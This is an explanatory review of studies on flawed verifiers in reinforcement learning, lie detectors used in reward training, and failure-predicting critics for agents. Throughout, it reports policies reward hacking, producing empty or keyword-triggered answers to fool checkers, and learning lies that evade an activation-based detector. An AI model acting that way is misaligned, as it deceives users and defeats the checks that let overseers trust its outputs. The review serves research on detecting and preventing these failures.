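The verifiers that replace reward models in mathematics and coding can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Researchers usually report a verifier's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall (also called the true-positive rate), the share of correct answers that it accepts.

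A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer using hand-written rules. It tends to reject correct answers in unexpected forms, such as 45° when the reference answer is π/4. A model-based verifier is a language model that judges whether the two answers match. It handles unusual forms better, but it tends to accept wrong answers.

### Scores on a fixed set of answers

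*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested both types of checker on 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

Three popular rule-based verifiers had a precision of about 99% or more on answers from a strong reasoning model. Their recall ranged from 78% to 95%, depending on the verifier and the dataset, and was lower on answers from stronger models. On general science questions, recall fell to between 35% and 58%.

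Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid verifier, which applies the rules first and uses a language model to check only the answers that the rules reject. On those answers, an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters had a precision of 68% and a recall of 49%. Fine-tuning the model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's raised precision to 73% and recall to 62%.

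Judging by how well random guessing did, slightly under a fifth of the rejected answers were correct. Both versions of the model therefore accepted roughly 5% of the wrong answers, but the fine-tuned one recognized more of the correct ones, so anyone choosing by these scores would have chosen it.

### What happened in training

Huang and colleagues used the verifiers to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The table shows the best checkpoint of each run. The first two results columns average scores over six mathematics tests, and the last gives scores on a science test. General-verifier is a public model already fine-tuned to check answers.

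| Reward | Precision and recall on rejected answers | Trained on DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Trained on Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | Trained on WebInstruct (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and off-the-shelf model | 68%, 49% | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and fine-tuned model | 73%, 62% | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and general-verifier | 90%, 86% | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

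At each checkpoint, the policy also answered 1,000 training questions so that the verifier's average reward could be compared with the reward GPT-4o would have given. With the fine-tuned verifier, the two rewards stayed close for about 450 steps on DeepScaleR. The verifier's reward then jumped while GPT-4o's fell steeply, because the policy had learned that the verifier would accept answers with no mathematical content. The rewards diverged in the same way after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on the science questions, where the policy ended up slightly worse than before training (35.9 versus 36.4).

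The split arose because the answers had changed. The standards had not, since GPT-4o had also labelled the test set and the fine-tuning data. The test set consisted of ordinary attempts to solve problems, and a verifier's error rate on those is a poor guide to how it treats answers that nobody would seriously give.

Huang and colleagues conclude that classification accuracy may not be a reliable guide to a verifier's value in training, but their results show the scores to be a poor guide only in the comparison between the 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning. Of the model-based verifiers tested, general-verifier had the highest average recall and tied for the highest average precision on the answers that the rules rejected, and training with it produced good policies on all three datasets. Each result comes from a single run.

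Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers directly with 13 types of empty or deceptive answers. All the verifiers that write out their reasoning accepted some of these, but the acceptance rates did not show which verifier the policy would exploit. The policy fooled the fine-tuned model mainly with two types of empty answer. The off-the-shelf model accepted one of those types about twice as often (21% versus 11%), yet the policy trained with that model never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find the off-the-shelf model's weaknesses, in which case a stronger policy might find them.

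The verifier xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of the deceptive answers in each of the six categories the paper highlights. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They argue that deceptive answers have less to exploit when the verifier doesn't reason in text first. xVerify-3B also had a precision of 90%, so in this case both the ordinary test and the deceptive answers correctly identified it as a good verifier.

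### When noise only slows training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that one number decides whether training with an imperfect verifier succeeds:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that guesses has J = 0. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

Their argument assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A correct answer then earns an average reward equal to the true-positive rate, and a wrong one earns the false-positive rate, so correct answers earn J more on average. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and divides by the standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a problem wrongly. In the simplest case, p changes at the rate

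−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. Wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. At zero, the policy drifts. Among positive values, a smaller J means slower training but the same final result, which Rad and colleagues summarize as "rate, not fate".

They estimate that training takes roughly twice as long when J = 0.5, but their equations imply a much longer delay in some cases. Suppose the verifier rejects half of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. The policy then needs about five times as many steps as with perfect rewards to reduce its error rate from 50% to 1%, and about 16 times as many to reach 0.1%. If the verifier instead accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, J is still 0.5, but training takes only about 1.4 times as long.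 While the policy is still mostly wrong, however, training is slower with the second verifier, because its frequent false positives make the rewards more variable and GRPO divides by that variation. So with a limited training budget, J alone does not determine how good the policy will be.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by adding random errors to the rewards of a model learning to write Python. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports the results at J = 0.3. Accuracy reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

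Other experiments in the review tested how much random error training can tolerate. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which makes J = 0.4. The theory predicts only slower learning at that value, and it doesn't explain why the two models reacted so differently.

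### Errors a policy can learn to trigger

The assumption behind J fails for many real verifiers. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error depends only on whether the answer is correct, so the policy can't influence it. A systematic error also depends on some feature of the question or answer, such as its format, and the policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

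Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer exactly. With correct rewards, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. They then built errors into the checker.

| Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors, at rates of 20% and 50% | Mostly a delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
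| Rejects all correct answers in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the correct number | Plateau at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | Plateau at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer that names a certain programming language | Collapse to almost zero |

The false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected answers in English, it at first rejected nearly every correct answer, but one model then switched to Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector.

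The false positives did more damage, and their initial rate did not predict how much. The original version of the checker that accepted nearby numbers allowed errors either above or below the correct answer. When Egashira and colleagues limited it to one direction, it accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policies ended up worse, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided errors taught the model to over- or underestimate.

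The two keywords had different effects because the models associated them with different behavior. The model added the polite word to otherwise normal working, but the name of the programming language led it to start writing code and making up its output.

### How the two accounts fit together

Rad and colleagues' theory can explain the plateaus. It allows the error rates to change during training, and J gives the direction of learning at each moment. When the checker accepted nearby numbers, its false-positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. It then accepted nearly everything, so J was close to zero and learning stopped.

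The theory can't explain the collapse. In the false-positive experiments, the checker accepted every correct answer, so J was 1 minus the false-positive rate and could never be negative. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers contain the keyword and 5% of those are correct, while 21.7% of the other answers are correct, for an overall accuracy of 20%. The checker accepts all the correct answers and 12% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.88, which looks excellent.

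But answers with the keyword always earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0.217 on average. A policy that can change only how often it uses the keyword will learn to use it every time, and its accuracy will fall to 5%. J falls from 0.88 to 0 without ever becoming negative. Rad and colleagues' formula predicts improvement throughout because it treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be accepted. If 30% of the keyword answers were correct instead of 5%, accuracy would rise to 30% and plateau.

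Egashira and colleagues measure this difference as "conditional advantage". They score each answer by its true reward relative to other answers to the same question, then average the scores of the answers that contain the trigger. A negative value means those answers are worse than usual. In their tests with three-word phrases as triggers, common phrases caused collapse when the value was negative and plateaus when it was positive. Rare phrases with negative values became rarer and did no harm. The damage depends on what the policy already tends to write, as in Shang and colleagues' sorting of reward errors.

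Researchers can estimate conditional advantage before training, using the starting policy's answers. But the estimate requires correct labels for those answers and a guess about which feature triggers the error. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, nobody would have known which feature to test until the policy exploited it.

Occasional correct rewards can also limit the harm. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker at every tenth step, learning was mostly delayed instead of reaching a plateau. To prevent collapse, they had to use the exact checker at every second step, and the policy still learned to produce the trigger in most cases.

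### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Experiments with planted keywords show what can go wrong, but not how often ordinary verifiers cause such damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) examined MBPP, a widely used coding benchmark whose tests accept some wrong programs. Zhang registered the main predictions and analyses before running the experiment.

In July 2026, Zhang reported training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps with five random seeds. One version was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang then used the larger set to score both versions on held-out tasks.

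Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the larger set. This small audit predicted on which tasks the original tests would reward faulty programs during training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.80. Repeats with two other models gave correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

Yet the faulty rewards had little measurable effect on the policy. Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests, but accuracy on held-out tasks was 0.20 points lower (90% confidence interval for the loss: −0.42 to 0.74). That was within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. But the margin is generous, since training improved accuracy by only about two points. A loss at the upper end of the interval would be more than a third of that gain.

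These errors are systematic, since the same wrong program passes the same tests every time. But they seem to lack a shared trigger that would let one habit earn rewards across many tasks. The wrong programs that Zhang examined resembled honest attempts, and the untrained models already made most of the typical mistakes. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set did not grow, even when Zhang extended training to 800 steps. About half of these programs were truly wrong, and the others failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits.

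The audit therefore predicted which tasks would give undeserved rewards, but not how much harm those rewards would do. Zhang warns against assuming that the reassuring result holds for larger models or longer training.

### Rubrics and the agreement score

Developers can grade answers to open-ended questions with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A language model, called the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026) compared two such verifiers on medical and scientific prompts.

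They first measured how often each verifier agreed with the majority of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each verifier and looked at the criteria for which the policy had gained credit since the previous checkpoint. The table shows the share of this new credit that all three stronger models rejected.

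| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The agreement score ranked the two verifiers correctly. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The other policy reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving.

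But undeserved rewards were much more common in training than the agreement score suggested. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all medical criteria in the initial test, whereas at least 39% of newly earned credit was wrong from the first checkpoint onward. The error rate is higher among newly credited criteria because they include every case in which a change in the answer fooled the verifier.

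Agreement also can't reveal flaws in the rubric, because the verifier and the stronger models apply the same criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that even when the policy was trained with the stronger verifier, judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no other judges. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is hidden. This difference should shrink as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. Within each of the four training runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from the stronger models, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The measure can therefore help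 a developer decide when to stop training, but not which verifier to choose before training.

### Seven flawed verifiers and an exact reference

A group of stronger models can still be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can compute the true reward. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. A language model must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. The program checks all 124,416 possible combinations of features to find which features mattered. The true reward is high when the explanation cites those features and few others.

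A November 2026 report describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on seven types of flawed verifier. For example, the sufficiency verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so it does not penalize irrelevant ones. The outcome-only verifier checks whether the explanation states the right decision, but it ignores the reasons.

The audit tested each verifier on pairs of prepared explanations with known true rewards. The verifier's selection error is how often it preferred the worse explanation, counting ties as half, which equals 1 minus preference accuracy. The audit also measured whether the verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. The table compares the audit results with the loss of true reward after 150 training steps, relative to training with the exact reward. Two values indicate two runs. In an informative step, the sampled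 explanations received different rewards, so the policy could learn from them.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average score error | Informative steps | Loss of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.158 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.204, 0.232 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.179 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 100% | 0.051 |
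| Misreads 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100% | 0.193, 0.223 |
| Misreads 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 100% | 0.230 |
| Uses outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | −0.003, 0.031 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.006 |
| Confuses similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 94%, 92% | 0.027, 0.065 |

The policies trained on the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers learned to pad their explanations with irrelevant features. The outcome-only verifier soon gave almost every explanation full marks, which left the policy nothing to learn from. Random misreading made the explanations worse without encouraging any particular trick. The last three verifiers caused little or no clear harm. The two runs with the exact reward differed by 0.067, so small losses in the table may be noise.

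The audit did predict the hacking, in that the padding occurred with verifiers that had a high selection error and scored explanations too generously. It was also right about the language-model judge. At the start of training, that judge gave an average score of 0.884 to explanations worth 0.731, and Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the policy to exploit it. But the audit showed that the judge ranked explanations well, and the policy trained with it ended up about as good as with the exact reward.

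Selection error alone did not identify hacking. The recall-only verifier and the one that misread 15% of features both had a selection error of about 0.19 and similar losses, but only the recall-only verifier led to padding. The direction of the average score error distinguished them. Spotting the outcome-only failure also required a short trial run to measure how often its rewards were all the same.

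Arunkumar and colleagues also claim that generous verifiers do 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones for the same amount of misranking that reaches the policy. They get that figure after multiplying selection error by the share of informative steps. Without this adjustment, the table's data give a slope of 0.60 for generous verifiers and 0.76 for harsh ones, which reverses the difference. The outcome-only verifier causes this reversal. Leaving it out raises the generous slope to about 1.0, which is still much less than 2.3 times the harsh slope.

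The audit in the table also came after the first set of training runs, so its fit to those runs is retrospective. But it came before the repeats, which used different software, two models and several settings. The sufficiency verifier reduced the true reward in all ten repeats, clearly in seven. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations Arunkumar and colleagues tested accounted for the difference. Their audit can therefore warn about the type of failure but can't yet predict its severity.

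### Correcting training with audited answers

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method is guaranteed to detect such failures from the training logs alone. Suppose a verifier accepts two answers. It gives the same rewards whether both are correct or the second is wrong, so the policy receives the same updates and the logs look identical. Any alarm based only on the logs must therefore go off equally often in both cases.

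The proof covers every pattern of correctness consistent with the verifier's decisions, so a guarantee requires some other source of information about which accepted answers are correct. The proof doesn't rule out warning signs that usually work, such as Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of answer probabilities.

Moya and colleagues obtain that information by auditing some of the accepted answers. They use the resulting labels to add a correction to each training update, which makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely. The correction works only if it is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's push towards the errors. In an experiment with a language model, training with the verifier alone raised the reward while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this decline. Their analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, but rule-based verifiers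 often do.

### Measuring verifiers on the policy's own answers

Gupta and Joshi's review, published in October 2026, recommends reporting a verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. It also recommends testing model-based verifiers with deceptive answers and comparing the training reward with a trusted reward. Its main conclusion is that how much harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and repeat it.

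The case for measuring twice is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In one test that did not involve training, the share of wrong answers that a verifier without reference answers correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers got stronger. Gupta and Joshi hypothesize the same decline for verifiers that do have a reference answer. Huang and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4o supports this in one case, since the growing gap between the two rewards means that false positives increasingly outnumbered false negatives on the policy's answers.

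The review also finds some value in ordinary accuracy scores. In one set of experiments, verifiers that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' results. Smaller differences in accuracy are less informative, and even a large one may bring little improvement. xVerify was far more accurate than a rule-based verifier on fixed answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

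Huang and colleagues' regular checks of their fine-tuned verifier on 1,000 questions showed when its scores diverged from GPT-4o's. The two had tracked each other for hundreds of steps, so a check only at the start would have missed the problem, and a check only at the end would have found it after the policy had collapsed. The best checkpoint of the DeepScaleR run still scored slightly higher than the policy trained with rules alone.

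## A lie detector used as part of the reward

A monitor that only raises alarms doesn't change the model it monitors. If developers also use the monitor's verdicts to train the model, the model may learn to exploit the monitor's mistakes, as models do with flawed verifiers. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, 2025) studied this kind of training. With the same detector, it produced some models that were mostly honest and others that gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time.

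Human labellers sometimes prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and having experts check every answer would be too expensive. Cundy and Gleave's method, Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), uses a lie detector to select the answers that experts should check.

### From paired answers to a trained policy

They first built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contains background facts, a user's question, an honest answer and a deceptive one. In one example, a farm's records show that new irrigation units raised efficiency by 10%, far less than the manufacturer promised. The honest answer reports the 10%, while the deceptive one claims almost 50%.

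The detector is a logistic regression classifier applied to the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it processes an answer. Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the conversations to train it and set its threshold. Its AUROC was 0.993 on the data reserved for training the policies.

Two simulated labellers then score the answers. The cheap one scores those that the detector passes, and tends to prefer lies. The trusted one scores the flagged answers and recognizes lies. An honest answer always gets a reward of 1, and the chances in the table follow from the Bradley-Terry formula.

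| Deceptive answer | Its reward | Chance that the label favors it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the detector | 2 | 73% |
| Flagged by the detector | −1 | 12% |

Next, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the preferred answers to get a reference policy. From this they trained further policies with either DPO, which used the labelled pairs directly, or GRPO, which used a reward model fitted to those pairs. They used the detector only to label the pairs, so a GRPO policy could learn about the detector's weaknesses only through the reward model. Other researchers penalize a policy directly when a monitor flags it during reinforcement learning, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) provides three environments for studying how to do this without teaching the policy to evade the monitor.

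### One detector, opposite outcomes

Cundy and Gleave compared three of the resulting policies in detail on 100 test prompts. GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive. The third column below follows from the label probabilities above.

| Training method | Detector's true-positive rate | Labels favoring the deceptive answer | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
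| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |

For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave deceptive answers 22% of the time before any of this training.

The labels favored honesty in all three cases, so the third policy didn't simply copy the majority preference. Its behavior makes sense only if it learned which lies the detector misses. If the detector's true-positive rate is t, an average lie earns 2 − 3t. At a rate of 57%, that is 0.29, well below the 1 that honesty earns, but a lie that always gets past the detector earns 2.

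This incentive exists at any true-positive rate below 100%, yet the first policy stayed honest. Cundy and Gleave's main explanation is that the reward model had too few examples of missed lies to learn from. With about 58,500 training pairs, a detector that catches 95% of lies misses about 2,900, while one that catches 57% misses about 25,000.

In a further experiment, a different reward model received the exact rewards instead of the noisy preference labels, which made it better at recognizing lies the detector had missed. Policies trained with it needed a more sensitive detector to become honest. A reward model that reproduces its labels more faithfully can therefore lead to a worse policy if the labels reward deception.

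### Sensitivity, the KL penalty and the training method

Under GRPO, the deception rate fell abruptly as the detector's true-positive rate rose. It was above 85% when the detector caught 60% to 70% of lies and below 25% when it caught more than 80%. The paper gives the point of the drop variously as about 60%, 70% and 75%, so its exact location is uncertain.

In the experiment with exact rewards, as the detector's true-positive rate rose from 70% to 88%, the policy's deception rate fell from about 90% to 25%, while the share of missed lies that the reward model recognized fell only from about 55% to 35%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the shortage of examples fully explains such a large drop in deception. GRPO may be part of the explanation, because it keeps reinforcing whatever earns more reward, so evasive lies can eventually dominate the policy's answers even if their advantage is small.

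A strong KL penalty can compensate for a weak detector. At a true-positive rate of about 68%, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.5 reduced deception from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. At a true-positive rate of about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. With a very weak penalty, training against the less sensitive detector also produced repetitive answers that filled in a fixed template. Gao and colleagues saw no benefit from the penalty at a given divergence, but Cundy and Gleave let the divergence change with the coefficient. The stronger penalty may have helped simply by keeping the policy closer to an honest starting point.

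DPO policies deceived less than 25% of the time at realistic true-positive rates. Their deception rate rose gradually as the detector became less sensitive, and the strength of the KL penalty made no significant difference. GRPO compares eight of the policy's own answers to each prompt, so it has many more chances to find wording that earns a high reward than DPO, which trains on prepared pairs. This is a plausible reason for the gap between the two methods, but only GRPO used a separate reward model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy training.

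### Answers unlike the detector's test data

At the threshold used in training, the detector caught 57% of the lies in the dataset but almost none of the deceptive GRPO policy's lies. Nearly all the policy's answers scored below that threshold, yet many scored far above the dataset's honest answers, so their scores resembled neither those of the honest examples nor those of the deceptive ones.

One test question asks whether independent auditors have verified a company's environmental achievements, which the AI system invented. The detector put the probability of lying at about 0.00000002 for the dataset's honest answer and more than 0.9999 for its deceptive answer. For two lies from a GRPO policy, it put the probability at 0.0006 and 0.12. One of these lies called the company's goals part of its verified strategy and said that no independent verification was needed.

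The scores still contained useful information, since a lower threshold would have caught many of the deceptive policy's answers, though it would also have raised more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would have helped less for the DPO policy, because its answers also had raised scores but 85% of them were honest. The answers of the GRPO policy trained at 95% had scores very similar to those of honest examples.

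Detector errors matter a lot here because the labels reward missed lies more than any other answer. Among the nine good reward models in *RewardBench 2*, even large differences in benchmark score hardly affected the PPO results. With the lie detector, raising the true-positive rate by 38 points lowered the deception rate by 85 points. But improving a detector from 60% to 70% may achieve almost nothing, while the next ten or twenty points can change the outcome completely.

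The AUROC could not have predicted any of this, because Cundy and Gleave used the same detector throughout and changed only its threshold. The outcome depended on the share of lies the detector caught at each threshold. Catching more than 99% of lies required flagging over 10% of honest answers, so the cost of checking false alarms limits how safe a developer can make the training.

### A replication with larger models

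In July 2026, the same research group published a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues). They trained Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used a variant of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near 0.15.

Sensitive detectors again produced mostly honest policies. At a true-positive rate of 99%, the share of answers that were deceptive and missed by a fixed detector fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The change from deception to honesty was more gradual than in the original experiment. Hollinsworth and colleagues think the most likely causes are the different control of the KL divergence and the shorter reward-model training.

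They also found that GPT-4o undercounted evasive lies under its original instructions. For an 8-billion-parameter policy trained at a true-positive rate of 70%, GPT-4o classified 57.5% of answers as deceptive under the old instructions and 74.0% under the new ones. A human annotator agreed with the new classification in 28 of 33 cases where the two differed. The low deception rates in the original paper may therefore be underestimates, though the annotator didn't check answers from those policies.

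The replication also suggests a test that takes less compute than training a policy. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often the reward model scored a missed lie above an honest answer. The more often it did, the more undetected deception the trained policy produced, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.87 for individual Llama models and 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen models. The reference policy's rate of undetected deception mattered about as much in most of their experiments. Larger models had less deceptive reference policies to begin with, which helps explain why they ended up more honest even though, with less sensitive detectors, their reward models favored missed lies more strongly.

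### When the detector comes from another dataset

A developer may have no labelled lies for the task. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained detectors on MASK, whose prompts pressure a model to lie, and on a set of 612 simple true and false statements, then applied them to DolusChat. They adjusted the thresholds to keep the true-positive rate at 90% and measured the share of honest answers the detectors flagged.

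| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| True and false statements | 14% | – |

With the less accurate detectors, the policies produced about as much undetected deception as with the original one. The main difference was that the trusted labeller would have to check more honest answers.

SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper version of the method, removes the trusted labeller and penalizes every flagged answer, including honest ones flagged by mistake. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary tests, deception rose again at true-positive rates above 90%, and they suspected these false alarms were the cause. Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't reproduce the rise, even with a detector that caught 99% of lies and flagged about half of the honest answers.

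A possible explanation is that the detector's false alarms add noise to the labels without reversing the overall preference for honesty. When the detector flags both answers in a pair, they get the same reward and the label is a coin flip. When it flags only the lie, the label favors the honest answer 88% of the time. If the detector's errors on the two answers are independent, about 69% of all labels still favor the honest answer.

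### Lies that nobody requested

In all these experiments, the background facts in each prompt reveal whether an answer is deceptive, so Hollinsworth and colleagues expect that a monitor reading only the text would do better than their detector. A detector based on activations would be most useful when the text doesn't reveal the lie, and neither study tests that case. The studies also use simulated labellers, and every training pair contains exactly one honest answer and one deceptive answer, with no other measure of the answers' quality.

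Having so many lies also makes the detector look more necessary than it is. At a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the trusted labeller would check 48,600 of about 120,000 answers. Collecting examples to train the detector takes another 6,000 checks. If a developer used all these checks on randomly chosen answers instead, deception would get an average reward of 0.64, still less than honesty. (Cundy and Gleave give −0.29, which does not follow from their reward values.) The detector is more useful when lies are rare. In Cundy and Gleave's example with 10% deceptive answers and a detector that needs fewer checks, the same calculation gives deception an average reward of 1.55 under random checks and −0.4 with the detector, assuming the policy doesn't learn to evade it.

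To get lies closer to a model's own style, Hollinsworth and colleagues also had Llama models write the deceptive answers. In most cases they asked the models to deceive, but some lies appeared without that instruction. The detector's AUROC on all these answers was 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for the 70-billion one. Yet at the threshold in use, it flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

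This is weaker evidence against the detector than it seems, because many of the spontaneous lies were subtle and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as clearly as the honest answer. But spontaneous lies made up only 9% and 4% of the deceptive test answers, so the overall AUROC mostly measured how well the detector recognized lies the researchers requested.

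## An accurate failure predictor that makes agents fail more often

A monitor can also intervene while an agent is running. Agents are language models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as web search. If the monitor predicts that an agent will fail, it can interrupt the agent and try to correct it. In *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), Vasudev, Russak and colleagues tested such a monitor, which they call a critic. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen before, yet acting on its warnings cut one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

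The critic is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier agent runs, labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. It estimates the probability that the current run will fail. If the estimate exceeds 0.6, the system interrupts the agent, up to three times per task. A rollback undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again. An appended warning leaves the last action in place and tells the agent that the action may lead to failure. Vasudev and colleagues tested both methods with and without recalibrating the critic's probabilities, which makes four versions.

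### Recoveries and disruptions

An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. To count both, Vasudev and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without the critic. In one comparison on 100 questions, they found 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions. The agent had answered 58 questions correctly on its own, so with the critic 47 answers stayed correct and 35 stayed wrong.

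| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
| Succeeds alone | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

Let p be the agent's failure rate on its own, r the share of those failures that interruption recovers, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. Recoveries then make up p × r of all tasks and disruptions make up (1 − p) × d, so

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

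This is positive when p × r > (1 − p) × d. Adding p × d to both sides gives p × (r + d) > d, so interruption helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

In the table, r is 7/42, or 17%, and d is 11/58, or 19%. The threshold is therefore 53%, but the agent failed only 42% of the time, and it gave four fewer correct answers with the critic than without it.

If interruption never rescues a failing run, the threshold is 100%, so even a high failure rate isn't enough for interruption to help. Vasudev and colleagues checked this on programming tasks where the model had to write a fix in a single attempt. Qwen-3-8B failed 90% of the time, and neither method of interruption helped.

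The rule that interruption helps when recoveries outnumber disruptions is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of results. Vasudev and colleagues cite its match with the direction of every effect they measured as support, but any results would have matched. The rule makes a prediction only when someone estimates r and d on some tasks and applies those estimates to others.

### Three agents on three benchmarks

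Vasudev and colleagues tested agents built on three language models on three benchmarks. HotPotQA questions require combining several facts, GAIA has assistant tasks that involve web browsing and other tools, and ALFWorld simulates household chores. The table gives average success rates over two or three runs.

| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
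| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
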